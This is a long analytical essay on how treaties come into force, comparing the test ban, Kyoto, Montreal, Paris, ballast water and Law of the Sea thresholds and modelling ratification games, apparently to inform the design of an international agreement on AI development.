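The most important missing element is on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, any party can ask for inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion, and the visit goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council agree. The council has 96 hours to act on a request. Until the treaty enters into force, there is no council, and the Commission can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 it held an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

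Inspections matter most for small explosions. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the monitoring network cannot reliably detect one below 500 tonnes, and Floyd says it will never be sensitive enough to detect explosions close to zero. A country can also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The United States alleges that China is secretly testing this way. The United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise the signs, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. If the treaty were in force and both countries belonged to it, the United States could have requested an inspection instead, but it would have needed the support of 29 other council members. China insisted during the negotiations that the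 United States and its allies should not have an automatic majority.

A preparatory body for an AI agreement would have a harder job than the test ban's. Johnson counts 23 stations around North Korea, in China, Japan and South Korea, that can record a nuclear test without North Korea's help. A training run produces no shock wave for stations abroad to record, so inspectors would need access to data centres. Under the test ban, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

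### Ways around the clause

The regular conferences of ratifying states cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify, including those that have not. There have been fourteen conferences since 1999, and 92 states attended the first, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*. The measures in the 2025 draft declaration were mostly seminars, lists of contacts and appeals to the missing states. The draft also expressed regret that those states had made no progress for many years.

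States cannot amend the clause either, because the treaty's amendment procedure does not apply until the treaty is in force. In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (2017), the law professor David Koplow therefore suggests a second treaty, an "Implementing Agreement" that would incorporate most of the test ban by reference and let each state waive the 44-state rule for itself. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they used a separate agreement to change the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on seabed mining before the convention entered into force.

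Koplow admits that the device is cumbersome and that ratification by the missing states would be better. International law has no settled method for rewriting a treaty that many states have ratified but that is not yet in force. The new agreement would bind only the states that joined it, so many governments would need their parliaments' approval again. Some, such as Britain, would also give up the protection they demanded in 1996.

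Johnson proposes provisional application instead, by agreement among the states that have already ratified. The test ban has no clause allowing this, so they would have to use the alternative in article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a separate agreement among "the negotiating States". India and the other holdouts were also negotiating states, and could argue that a smaller group has no right to make such an agreement. The ratifying states could reply that it would bind only themselves. Even if they were right, any of them could withdraw by giving notice, so the arrangement would be little more secure than a moratorium.

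Both plans also risk losing monitoring data. The United States, Russia and China together host 83 of the 337 planned monitoring facilities, or about a quarter. All three belong to the Preparatory Commission as signatories. If the ratifying states replaced it with an organisation in which the three had no vote, they might stop sending data. The new organisation could then inspect sites in Britain or France, which nobody suspects of testing, but it would be less able to monitor the countries that might test.

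### Would a softer rule have worked?

The clause is certainly the legal reason the treaty is not in force. Applying rules from other arms control treaties to the actual ratifications shows what it cost:

| Rule | When the ratifications would have met it |
|---|---|
| any 65 states, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | by January 2008 at the latest, when 144 had ratified |
| any three of the five recognised nuclear powers | June 2000 |
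| Russia, Britain, the United States and 40 others, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | never |
| all five recognised nuclear powers | never |

The first two rules would have made the treaty binding on Britain, France and Russia, which had carried out 970 tests between them by Koplow's count. Most other ratifying states had already renounced nuclear weapons, so the ban would have changed little for them. Any rule that required US ratification would have kept the treaty from entering into force, even if no other state had a veto.

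Of the nine missing states, Russia is therefore the only one that a softer rule would have bound. Instead of revoking its ratification in 2023, it would have had to use the withdrawal clause, give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. A government determined to match the United States might have done that. Russia had also been one of the strongest supporters of the strict rule, so it might never have ratified a treaty without that rule, or might have ratified only with its own conditions, as Britain did with the arms traffic convention.

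A softer rule would not have bound the other eight, but it might have put more pressure on them to join, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline seems to have done with the US Senate. That convention had the votes it needed by then, though, while the test ban lacked even a simple majority in 1999, and its opponents in the Senate objected to its substance. The strict rule gave them some reassurance, since the ban would not have bound the United States until China, India and North Korea had ratified too, but this did not persuade them.

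China's decision depends largely on the American one. Officials in Beijing told Johnson in October 2012 that China would be ready to ratify once US ratification was certain. They had seriously considered ratifying first, but concluded that China would lose its leverage, as they thought Russia had in 2000. Indian officials and scholars told her that reopening the debate was pointless until both the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan was waiting for India. These private conversations took place more than a decade ago, and officials risked little by making promises in them. Still, each government was waiting for a rival to ratify, and it would have had the same reason to wait if the treaty had required a set number of ratifications instead of listing specific states.

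A softer entry-into-force rule might have changed India's behavior during the negotiations. It would have met one of India's two objections, and might have allowed the Conference on Disarmament to adopt the treaty by consensus. But it would not have given India the disarmament timetable it wanted, and India's tests in 1998 suggest that it meant to keep its options open. Egypt, Iran and Israel may be tying their decisions to regional disputes. North Korea has ignored both the treaty and repeated demands from the UN Security Council, so a different rule would hardly have changed its position.

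The length of the list may still have made the important holdouts more comfortable staying out. As long as North Korea refuses to ratify, American ratification cannot bring the treaty into force or make inspections possible. This gives a president little to offer reluctant senators and lets every missing state point to eight others that have not ratified. A rule that named only the United States and China would also give each of them a veto, but once one had ratified, the other would be the only country holding up the treaty.

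## Climate, ozone, shipping and seabed treaties that required a share

The test ban's list of required states gave Bangladesh the same power to block the treaty as the United States. A weighted threshold avoids this by counting each state according to its share. No major arms control treaty has used one in full, and Open Skies used its quotas only to draw up a list of required states. The best-known examples of weighted thresholds come from treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and shipping, which also set a minimum number of states.

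| Treaty | States required | Share required | Date of the figures | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals | 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions | 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 | 35% of merchant shipping tonnage | current | February 2004 | September 2017 |
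| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | latest reported by December 2015 | December 2015 | November 2016 |

Treaties that required a larger share did not necessarily take longer to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol required the largest share and took less than sixteen months, while the ballast water convention required the smallest and took more than thirteen years.

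### How the Kyoto Protocol came to depend on Russia

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Under article 25, quoted in a United Nations history of the protocol, it would enter into force ninety days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Developing countries, which had no cuts to make, counted towards the 55 countries but not towards the share of emissions.

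The governments at Kyoto used a fixed table of shares, in which the United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. The fifteen members of the European Union together had about 24. A state needed more than 45 per cent to block the protocol alone, so no country had a veto when the protocol opened for signature. If the United States stayed out, the others would still have 63.9 per cent.

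In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. It could still enter into force, but the other industrialised countries' combined share of emissions was only 8.9 percentage points above the required threshold, which gave Russia a veto it had not had before.

| Countries that refuse | Share held by the rest | Share that can still stay out | Other countries able to block alone |
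|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 45% | none |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

Japan's 8.5 per cent was slightly too small to block the protocol alone, but Japan could have blocked it together with Australia or Canada. Japan ratified on 4 June 2002, and the Australian government announced the next day that it would not. Germany's position mattered less than the table suggests, because the EU countries had agreed to ratify together. As a group, they could also have blocked the protocol once the United States was out, but they were its strongest supporters.

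Iceland became the 55th country to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in May 2002, which met the condition on the number of countries. The EU's own ratification did not count, according to *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*, so its members' emissions were not counted twice. The condition on emissions took another two and a half years to meet. By the middle of 2003, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent of the relevant emissions. Without Russia, adding Australia and every other small holdout would have raised that to only 46.5 per cent.

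If the threshold had been 40 per cent, the protocol would have met it without Russia in December 2002, when Poland and Canada ratified. A threshold of 65 per cent would have given the United States a veto from the start, and the protocol would never have entered into force.

### What Russia got for ratifying

Russia gained its most valuable concession in 1997, when it negotiated a target that let it emit as much per year, on average, from 2008 to 2012 as it had in 1990. The collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions by about a third, and it could sell its unused allowances to other countries. Russia did not yet have a veto, so the entry-into-force rule doesn't explain this concession.

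The next concession fits the bargaining explanation better. In July 2001, four months after Bush's decision, governments meeting in Bonn limited the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests to about 17 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more. By November the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and a conference in Marrakesh that month raised the limit to 33 million tonnes.

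According to the United Nations history, the Marrakesh Accords led to ratification as a whole package of thirty-nine decisions, which supplied the rules for putting the protocol into practice. Most governments would have wanted such rules before accepting binding limits, regardless of who had a veto. The accords as a whole are therefore much weaker evidence of Russian leverage than the timing of the forest decision, which is itself only suggestive.

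In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO). At the same summit, President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility over trade would help, and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. This is the clearest public link between Russia's ratification and something it wanted. But the EU had its own reasons for a trade agreement, including a Russian promise to raise gas prices for industry, and no published text made ratification a condition. Russia deposited its ratification in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

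The American withdrawal also made the protocol less attractive to Russia. The United States would probably have been the largest buyer of Russia's spare allowances, and the expected price of those allowances fell once it pulled out. Russia now had reason to delay ratifying, both because it could demand more in return and because it had less to gain from the treaty itself.

The protocol's supporters got little direct restraint on Russian emissions in return, because Russia was already far below its limit. They needed its ratification mainly to make their own limits binding. A weighted threshold can therefore give a veto to a state whose participation adds little to the treaty's purpose, if the threshold is based on something other than what the treaty requires that state to give up.

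The 1990 baseline increased Russia's weight, because by 2000 Russian emissions had fallen by more than a third and American emissions had grown by about a sixth. But using 2000 figures would not have made it easier for the protocol to enter into force. On a rough estimate, they would have raised the American share above 40 per cent and left the other countries together only a few points above the required share. Russia would still have had a veto, and a smaller emitter such as Canada would probably have had one too.

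### The ozone protocol and its fixed starting date

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under its entry-into-force clause, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. If not, it would take effect ninety days after they met the conditions. Its parent treaty, a general convention on the ozone layer, also had to be in force.

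A state could block the Montreal Protocol's entry into force alone only if it accounted for more than a third of world consumption of the controlled substances. The United States accounted for roughly 30 per cent, so it probably fell just short of that share, but the threshold was hard to meet without it. The United States ratified in April 1988, Japan in September, the Soviet Union in November, and the European Community and most of its members on 16 December. About thirty ratifications covered more than 80 per cent of consumption by the new year, and the protocol entered into force on schedule on 1 January 1989.

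The fixed date gave governments time to prepare before the treaty took effect. It may also have encouraged them to finish ratifying, as the approaching start of the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 1997. Other conditions helped more. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, the largest of them expected to sell substitutes, and scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The American government had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

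The required share also made the protocol's trade rules effective. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries outside it. The threshold guaranteed that parties would make up most of the market, so producers outside were certain to lose many customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention also had a trade ban, but its threshold only counted states, so it did not guarantee that parties would make up most of the market.

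The threshold brought in the states causing the damage in 1986, but its baseline also failed to account for later growth in use. China and India used few of these chemicals then, so the protocol could enter into force without them, even though both planned to make many more refrigerators. To get them to join, the parties had to agree to a fund that would help developing countries pay for substitutes. India joined in 1992, a year after China, which later became the world's largest producer of CFCs.

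### Paris and the joint American and Chinese ratification

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 extended the Kyoto formula to every country. According to the United Nations depositary notice *Paris Agreement* (2016), the agreement would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties to the climate convention, together accounting for an estimated 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions, had joined.

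China had about 20 per cent of emissions in the official table, and the United States about 18. Even together they could not have blocked the agreement, because the other countries held 62 per cent. But if both had stayed out, the rest would have had only seven points more than the agreement required, and Russia, with 7.5 per cent, would again have had a veto. Russia did not join until October 2019.

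On 3 September 2016 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping presented their ratifications of the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou, China. The two dozen countries that had already ratified, many of them small islands, accounted for about 1 per cent of emissions. China and the United States raised the total to 39 per cent. Ratifying together also meant that neither had to commit before the other, the problem that had held up the arms traffic convention.

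Others then moved quickly to meet a deadline. The parties could hold their first formal meeting at the United Nations climate conference opening on 7 November only if they met the conditions by 7 October, as the GHG Management Institute's *Paris Agreement Ratification Update* (2016) explained. Sixty parties had joined by 21 September, according to Bioenergy International (2016). India ratified on 2 October. Three days later the EU, Canada and nine other countries took the emissions share past the threshold, according to the United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016).

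The EU had waited to ratify Kyoto together with all fifteen of its members, but it deposited its ratification of the Paris Agreement alongside seven of its 28. DW's *UN* (2016) put the total that day at 56.75 per cent of emissions, while Bioenergy International later gave 58.82 per cent. Both figures cleared the 55 per cent threshold, but the discrepancy would have mattered if the total had been closer to it.

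The Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target and imposed no penalty for missing it. Obama could therefore bring the United States in by executive action, without the two-thirds Senate majority that Kyoto would have needed. The speed of the Paris ratifications is weak evidence that the same governments would quickly accept a binding limit, such as a cap on AI training.

The United States could also leave easily by executive action. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that it would withdraw, but parties could not give notice during the agreement's first three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The first American withdrawal therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. The United States rejoined under President Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country left again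 a year later.

Neither withdrawal ended the agreement, because a treaty has to meet its entry-into-force threshold only once. Without the United States, the countries that had ratified by 5 October 2016 would have accounted for about 41 per cent of emissions, far below the required share. Many more had joined by the time the United States left, and the UNFCCC's status page, *Paris Agreement*, lists 194 of the climate convention's 198 parties as members.

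These percentages came from a fixed table that used the latest emissions each country had officially reported by the day governments adopted the agreement. The figures dated from 2013 for the United States, 2005 for China and 2000 for India. This spared negotiators from arguing over estimates, but it understated the shares of countries whose emissions had grown since their last report, above all China.

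### Ballast water and a share that kept moving

Ships take on water as ballast and can release invasive species when they discharge it in another port. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat or otherwise manage this water. It was to enter into force twelve months after ratification by 30 states with a combined 35 per cent of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Unlike Kyoto and Montreal, it fixed no year for measuring the share, so the share could change whenever owners bought, scrapped or re-registered ships.

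| Date | States | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| spring 2014 | 38 | 30.38% |
| later in 2014 | 40 | 30.25% |
| October 2014 | 42 | 32.02% |
| October 2015 | 44 | 32.89% |
| December 2015 | 47 | 34.35% |
| March 2016 | 48 | 34.82% |
| September 2016 | 52 | 35.14% |
| October 2016 | 53 | 53.28% |

IMO (2014), a committee report of the International Maritime Organization, shows that the ballast water convention had more than enough states by 2014. It still needed almost five more percentage points of tonnage. Two more states then ratified, but the share fell to 30.25 per cent, according to *Ballast water management and regulation*, a notice to shipowners from the marine insurer Skuld. Fleets outside the convention had evidently grown faster than those inside it, so the treaty could move further from its threshold even as states joined.

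The worst confusion came in November 2015, when Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified. The IMO took its tonnage figures from a private company, IHS Maritime & Trade, which normally supplied them twice a year. The latest figures suggested that the convention had passed 35 per cent, but some were unverified. Seatrade Maritime (2015) reported that industry sources put the margin at only 0.02 to 0.03 per cent.

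Some parties had also gained tonnage and others had lost it between June and November. The IMO's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, ordered a full check of the tonnage figures for the dates when the three states ratified, according to IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015). For several weeks nobody knew whether the twelve-month wait had started. If the first figures held, the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016.

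The recent ratifications had not added enough tonnage to trigger entry into force. In January, IMO announced in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) that the 47 states had at most 34.56 per cent. The final check reduced this to 34.35 per cent, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO* (2016). Seatrade Maritime (2016) later reported that Indonesia's fleet was smaller than its records showed.

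Treatment systems cost shipowners millions of dollars, and most did not want to buy them before they knew when the rules would apply. Manufacturers had meanwhile expanded production for customers who were not ready to buy, according to a comment in Seatrade Maritime. An AI agreement that required companies to modify data centres could cause the same problems if its starting date depended on disputed figures.

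Finland, with about 0.14 per cent of world tonnage, met the threshold when it acceded on 8 September 2016, bringing the total to 35.1441 per cent, according to IMO (2016). Panama, which had the world's largest fleet, joined six weeks later with 18 per cent. If Panama had joined in the spring of 2014, the convention would have passed its threshold at once and could have entered into force more than two years earlier.

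No single state could block the ballast water convention, because that would have taken more than 65 per cent of world tonnage. It was delayed because many governments hesitated at once. Shipowners doubted that the approved equipment worked reliably, and the United States was writing separate rules that the same ships would also have to meet. A low threshold keeps one state from blocking a treaty, but widespread doubts about the treaty's requirements can still delay it.

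Using tonnage caused a further problem because a ship's tonnage counts for the country where it is registered, which may have no other connection with the owner. Panama and a few other countries run large registries for foreign owners, so they carry far more weight than their own shipping industries would give them. Owners who dislike the rules can also move a ship to another flag, so ratifying could reduce a country's share. A treaty with a threshold based on computing power would need to specify whether chips count for the country where they are located or the one whose company controls them.

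Freezing the figures would have prevented the confusion of 2015, since everyone could have calculated the total in advance. But the frozen shares would have been twelve years old by the time Finland joined. Drafters of an AI treaty could freeze the figures at adoption, as the Paris Agreement's drafters did. Because computing power changes so quickly, they could also set a date for replacing the figures if the treaty is still not in force. States would then know which ratifications were required for a few years at a time, although some might delay ratifying until the next figures if they expected those to give them a veto.

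A single share can also measure the wrong group. The 2009 Hong Kong convention on ship recycling required 15 states with 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, but most old ships end up in the breaking yards of a few South Asian countries. The treaty therefore also required the ratifying states' maximum annual recycling volume over the previous ten years to equal at least 3 per cent of their own merchant tonnage (IMO 2016). Shipowning states alone could not meet this condition, which delayed the treaty until Bangladesh and Liberia joined in June 2023. The treaty entered into force two years later.

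### The Law of the Sea Convention reaches sixty

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention was to enter into force twelve months after the sixtieth ratification, regardless of which states ratified. Most governments accepted its provisions on navigation, fishing and territorial waters. The dispute was over Part XI, which put deep seabed mining under an international authority.

Part XI required mining companies to share technology with developing countries and to accept limits on production. It also created an international mining enterprise that would compete with those companies. The United States refused to sign, and other industrialised countries held back from ratifying. By the end of the 1980s, all the ratifications except those of Iceland and Yugoslavia had come from developing states, according to a paper approved by officials from the European Community and its members and published by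 the European Commission.

Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 16 November 1993. Only one developed state had joined by then, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on United Nations talks. The convention was therefore due to enter into force a year later without the states with the money and technology to mine the seabed. The seabed authority would have had few rich members to pay for it and no mining to supervise.

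Governments had already been seeking a solution through informal consultations, which began at the United Nations in July 1990 and included countries that had invested in seabed mining as well as developing countries. The sixtieth ratification set a deadline for the talks. Delegates worked from a compromise text known as the "boat paper", and by early June 1994 they were revising a full draft agreement. The General Assembly adopted it on 28 July by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). This was less than four months before the convention took effect.

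The deadline was only one reason for the compromise. The Cold War had ended, and many governments had come to favour markets more, a change the agreement's preamble mentions. Seabed mining also looked less urgent than it had in 1982. In January 1994 a group of experts concluded that commercial production would not begin before the decade 2001 to 2010 (de Marffy-Mantuano, 1995, *The Procedural Framework of the Agreement Implementing the 1982 United Nations Convention*). Concessions were easier for developing countries because the income they were giving up might not arrive for years.

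The new agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. From then on, any state that ratified the convention automatically accepted the agreement, so no newcomer could choose the old mining rules.

### Adding a capability condition

Article 6 of the 1994 agreement, quoted by the NUS Centre for International Law, required 40 states to consent. At least seven had to come from a group defined by its investments in seabed mining, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries. The convention had entered into force with developing countries alone, but the agreement could not.

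A 1982 resolution on early investors defined the group. It covered France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, whose governments or state companies had explored the seabed. It also covered Belgium, Britain, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which had companies in four international mining consortia. Developing states that had invested enough could also qualify. The rule required only some of the group, so no single member had a veto.

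The dates in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* show that the capability condition delayed entry into force by about nine months. Forty states had consented by September 1995, but the rule also required five developed investors, and by 20 June 1996 only Germany, Italy, France and Japan had joined. India, China and South Korea had already joined on the developing countries' side. The Netherlands deposited its consent on 28 June, and the agreement entered into force thirty days later. Including the states that could mine was worth this short delay.

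In the meantime, most states that had supported the agreement applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994, when the convention itself took effect, though they could opt out. This kept the old mining rules from operating while parliaments considered the new ones, and it let the United States take part in the authority before ratifying. But provisional application would have ended on 16 November 1998 if the investors' condition was still unmet, so they could not postpone a decision forever.

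A simplified procedure also reduced the number of new ratifications needed. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign the agreement and become bound a year after its adoption, unless it objected. Sixteen states joined this way on 28 July 1995. Koplow's proposed agreement to rescue the test ban could copy this procedure for governments whose laws allow it, although that agreement is meant to take effect without the missing powers rather than bring them in.

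The United States has still not joined. President Bill Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate had not approved them by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)* (2026). In April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under an American law, without going through the authority. The investors' condition therefore did not bring in the United States, whose objections had done most to produce the agreement. But if the rule had specifically required US ratification, the agreement would never have entered into force, and the 1982 mining rules would have returned when provisional application ended.

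## What formal models say about thresholds

A government that wants a treaty to succeed may still not ratify it, because it fears being bound while a rival stays free or because it hopes to enjoy the treaty's benefits without joining. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as separate problems. A well-chosen threshold can remove the fear of going first, but it prevents free riding only if the other governments would really abandon the treaty when one refuses to join.

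### Two rival powers

Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. The table shows how much each power values each outcome. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their order matters.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −4, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

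This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 0 instead of −4 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

A treaty could require restraint and take effect only when both powers have ratified it. We assume for now that its parties obey it. If B ratifies, A gets 3 by ratifying and 0 by staying out, because A's refusal leaves B free to race too. If B stays out, the treaty never takes effect and A gets 0 either way. Ratifying is therefore never worse for A than staying out, and A can ratify first without trusting B.

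A count threshold of twenty gives no such protection once twenty small states have ratified, because the treaty binds each power as soon as it joins. If A ratifies and B doesn't, A gets −4. If B has already ratified, A gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining. A does better outside in both cases, so the treaty doesn't change what either power does. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoided this problem because the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, were already willing to give them up.

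The loss of 4 would take months to arrive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading AI power and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. The twelve months are an assumption taken from a scenario, and Scher and colleagues estimate about six. On either estimate, a leader would risk little by ratifying a few weeks before its rival, but it could lose its lead if it waited a year for the rival's parliament to approve the treaty.

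Requiring both powers to ratify doesn't guarantee that they will. If each expects the other to stay out, neither loses anything by staying out too. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out the same feature in models with many states, where one state joining alone changes nothing if no others have joined. Ratifying takes no effort in the two-power game, but a real government has to devote time and political support to it, and may not bother if it doubts that its rival will ratify. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats thresholds as a remedy for this kind of uncertainty. They work like a crowdfunding campaign that collects no money until the pledges reach the target.

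### Racing in secret

The entry-into-force rule solves the problem of who goes first, but it does not stop cheating once the treaty is in force. If B complies, A still gets 4 by racing in secret and only 3 by complying, and B faces the same temptation. The parties need inspections to solve this problem.

Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching A early enough for B to resume its own development, in which case both race and A gets 0. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) to A on average, which is no more than 3 if *p* is at least one quarter. The required probability rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 4, *p* would have to be at least three quarters.

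Gan adds the cost of inspections. In his model, two powers can sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. This becomes harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computing power. A country that cheated could then reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years of the pause, and the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

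The exact number of months depends on invented values and means little, but the direction of the result matters for entry into force. A pause that the two powers applied provisionally while other states ratified would use up some of this time. The four months of provisional application before the treaty on conventional forces in Europe took effect would fit easily within it, but the ten-year wait for Open Skies would not. Delay before a pause begins could also make the agreement harder to police, if the follower builds data centres while parliaments debate. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

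*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms, and Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Secrecy similarly makes mutual restraint harder to sustain in this model, because each firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts when it can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them.

### If winning is worth less than restraint

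In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this preference, arguing that racing is dangerous even for the winner. It assigns each side a value of 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 0 if it alone holds back, and something between 0 and 3 if both race. Each side then wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Philosophers call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

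In a stag hunt, a threshold that requires both powers to ratify would be almost sufficient. It protects whichever ratifies first, and neither gains by cheating afterwards, since cheating yields 3 and complying yields 5. Even a count threshold might work, because a power that saw its rival ratify would want to follow. The first to ratify would still need to be confident that its rival saw the payoffs the same way.

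Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that both games can arise from one model. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far one state leads and how much winning is worth. When the two states are nearly level and fear each other more than catastrophe, both race. When they fear catastrophe most, both pause without needing a treaty. A rule that requires both states to ratify would help most in the range between these cases, where each will pause only if the other does.

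The fourth possibility is harder for a treaty to deal with. The leader fears catastrophe and pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A treaty that requires both to ratify gives the laggard no reason to join, because the leader will pause even if the laggard's refusal stops the treaty from taking effect. The leader could threaten to race unless the laggard ratified, but the laggard would not believe the threat.

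### Ten equal states

Free riding is a problem for treaties with many possible members. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studies agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so every state must find it worthwhile to join and stay. States in the paper's model choose how much to cut pollution, but the logic is easier to see in a simpler version where each state either restrains itself or does not.

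In an example with ten equal states, a state that practises restraint loses 5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1.5. A state that practises restraint alone has a net loss of 3.5. If all ten do, each gains 15 and loses 5, for a net gain of 10.

If *k* states form a coalition and restrain themselves, each member gets 1.5*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 1.5*k*. The members decide together, so they restrain themselves only if this makes them better off than doing nothing. That requires 1.5*k* > 5, so the coalition needs at least four members.

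By the usual test, a treaty coalition lasts if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
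| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 13.5 |

Only a coalition of four passes both parts of the test and achieves anything. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider that joined would get 2.5 instead of 6. In any larger coalition, a member does better by leaving, because the others keep restraining themselves without it. With a coalition of four, the ten states get a total of 40, when they could have had 100.

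With a hundred such states, the stable coalition would still have only four members, and the group would get 4 per cent of what full cooperation could bring. This matches Barrett's best-known result, that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem. But some environmental treaties have nearly universal membership. Finus (2004) observes in *Modesty pays* that the standard model cannot explain these treaties, and lists minimum participation clauses among the changes to the model that might.

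Suppose the treaty of the ten states needs all ten ratifications to enter into force. If the other nine ratify, the last state gets 10 by joining and 0 by staying out. It cannot free ride, because the others won't restrain themselves without it. Every state is in the same position, so all have reason to ratify. But a single refusal, perhaps over an unrelated dispute or after a change of government, leaves every state with 0. Under the weaker arrangement, four states would still have gone ahead.

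A threshold of ten makes every state decisive only until the treaty enters into force. After that, if one state withdraws, the other nine remain bound unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the withdrawing state would get a payoff of 13.5 instead of 10.

### Why parties choose a lower threshold

Governments can pick any threshold, but few choose full participation. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model the choice in three stages. Countries first set the number of members the treaty needs, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In the model, only some countries join, and their coalition depends on the threshold to hold together. Often all countries accept the threshold, including those that don't intend to sign.

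The ten-state game shows why a state that will end up outside the treaty would vote for a threshold. Without one, four states join and an outsider gets 6. With a threshold of seven, an outsider gets 10.5 and a member 5.5. Each of the seven members has reason to stay, because the treaty fails if it leaves. Members and outsiders are both better off than with no treaty.

But the game doesn't determine which three states stay outside, and each state would like to be one of them. If the states decide in a known order, the first three can refuse, and the last seven must then ratify or lose everything. A threshold below full participation therefore rewards governments that can convincingly commit early to staying out.

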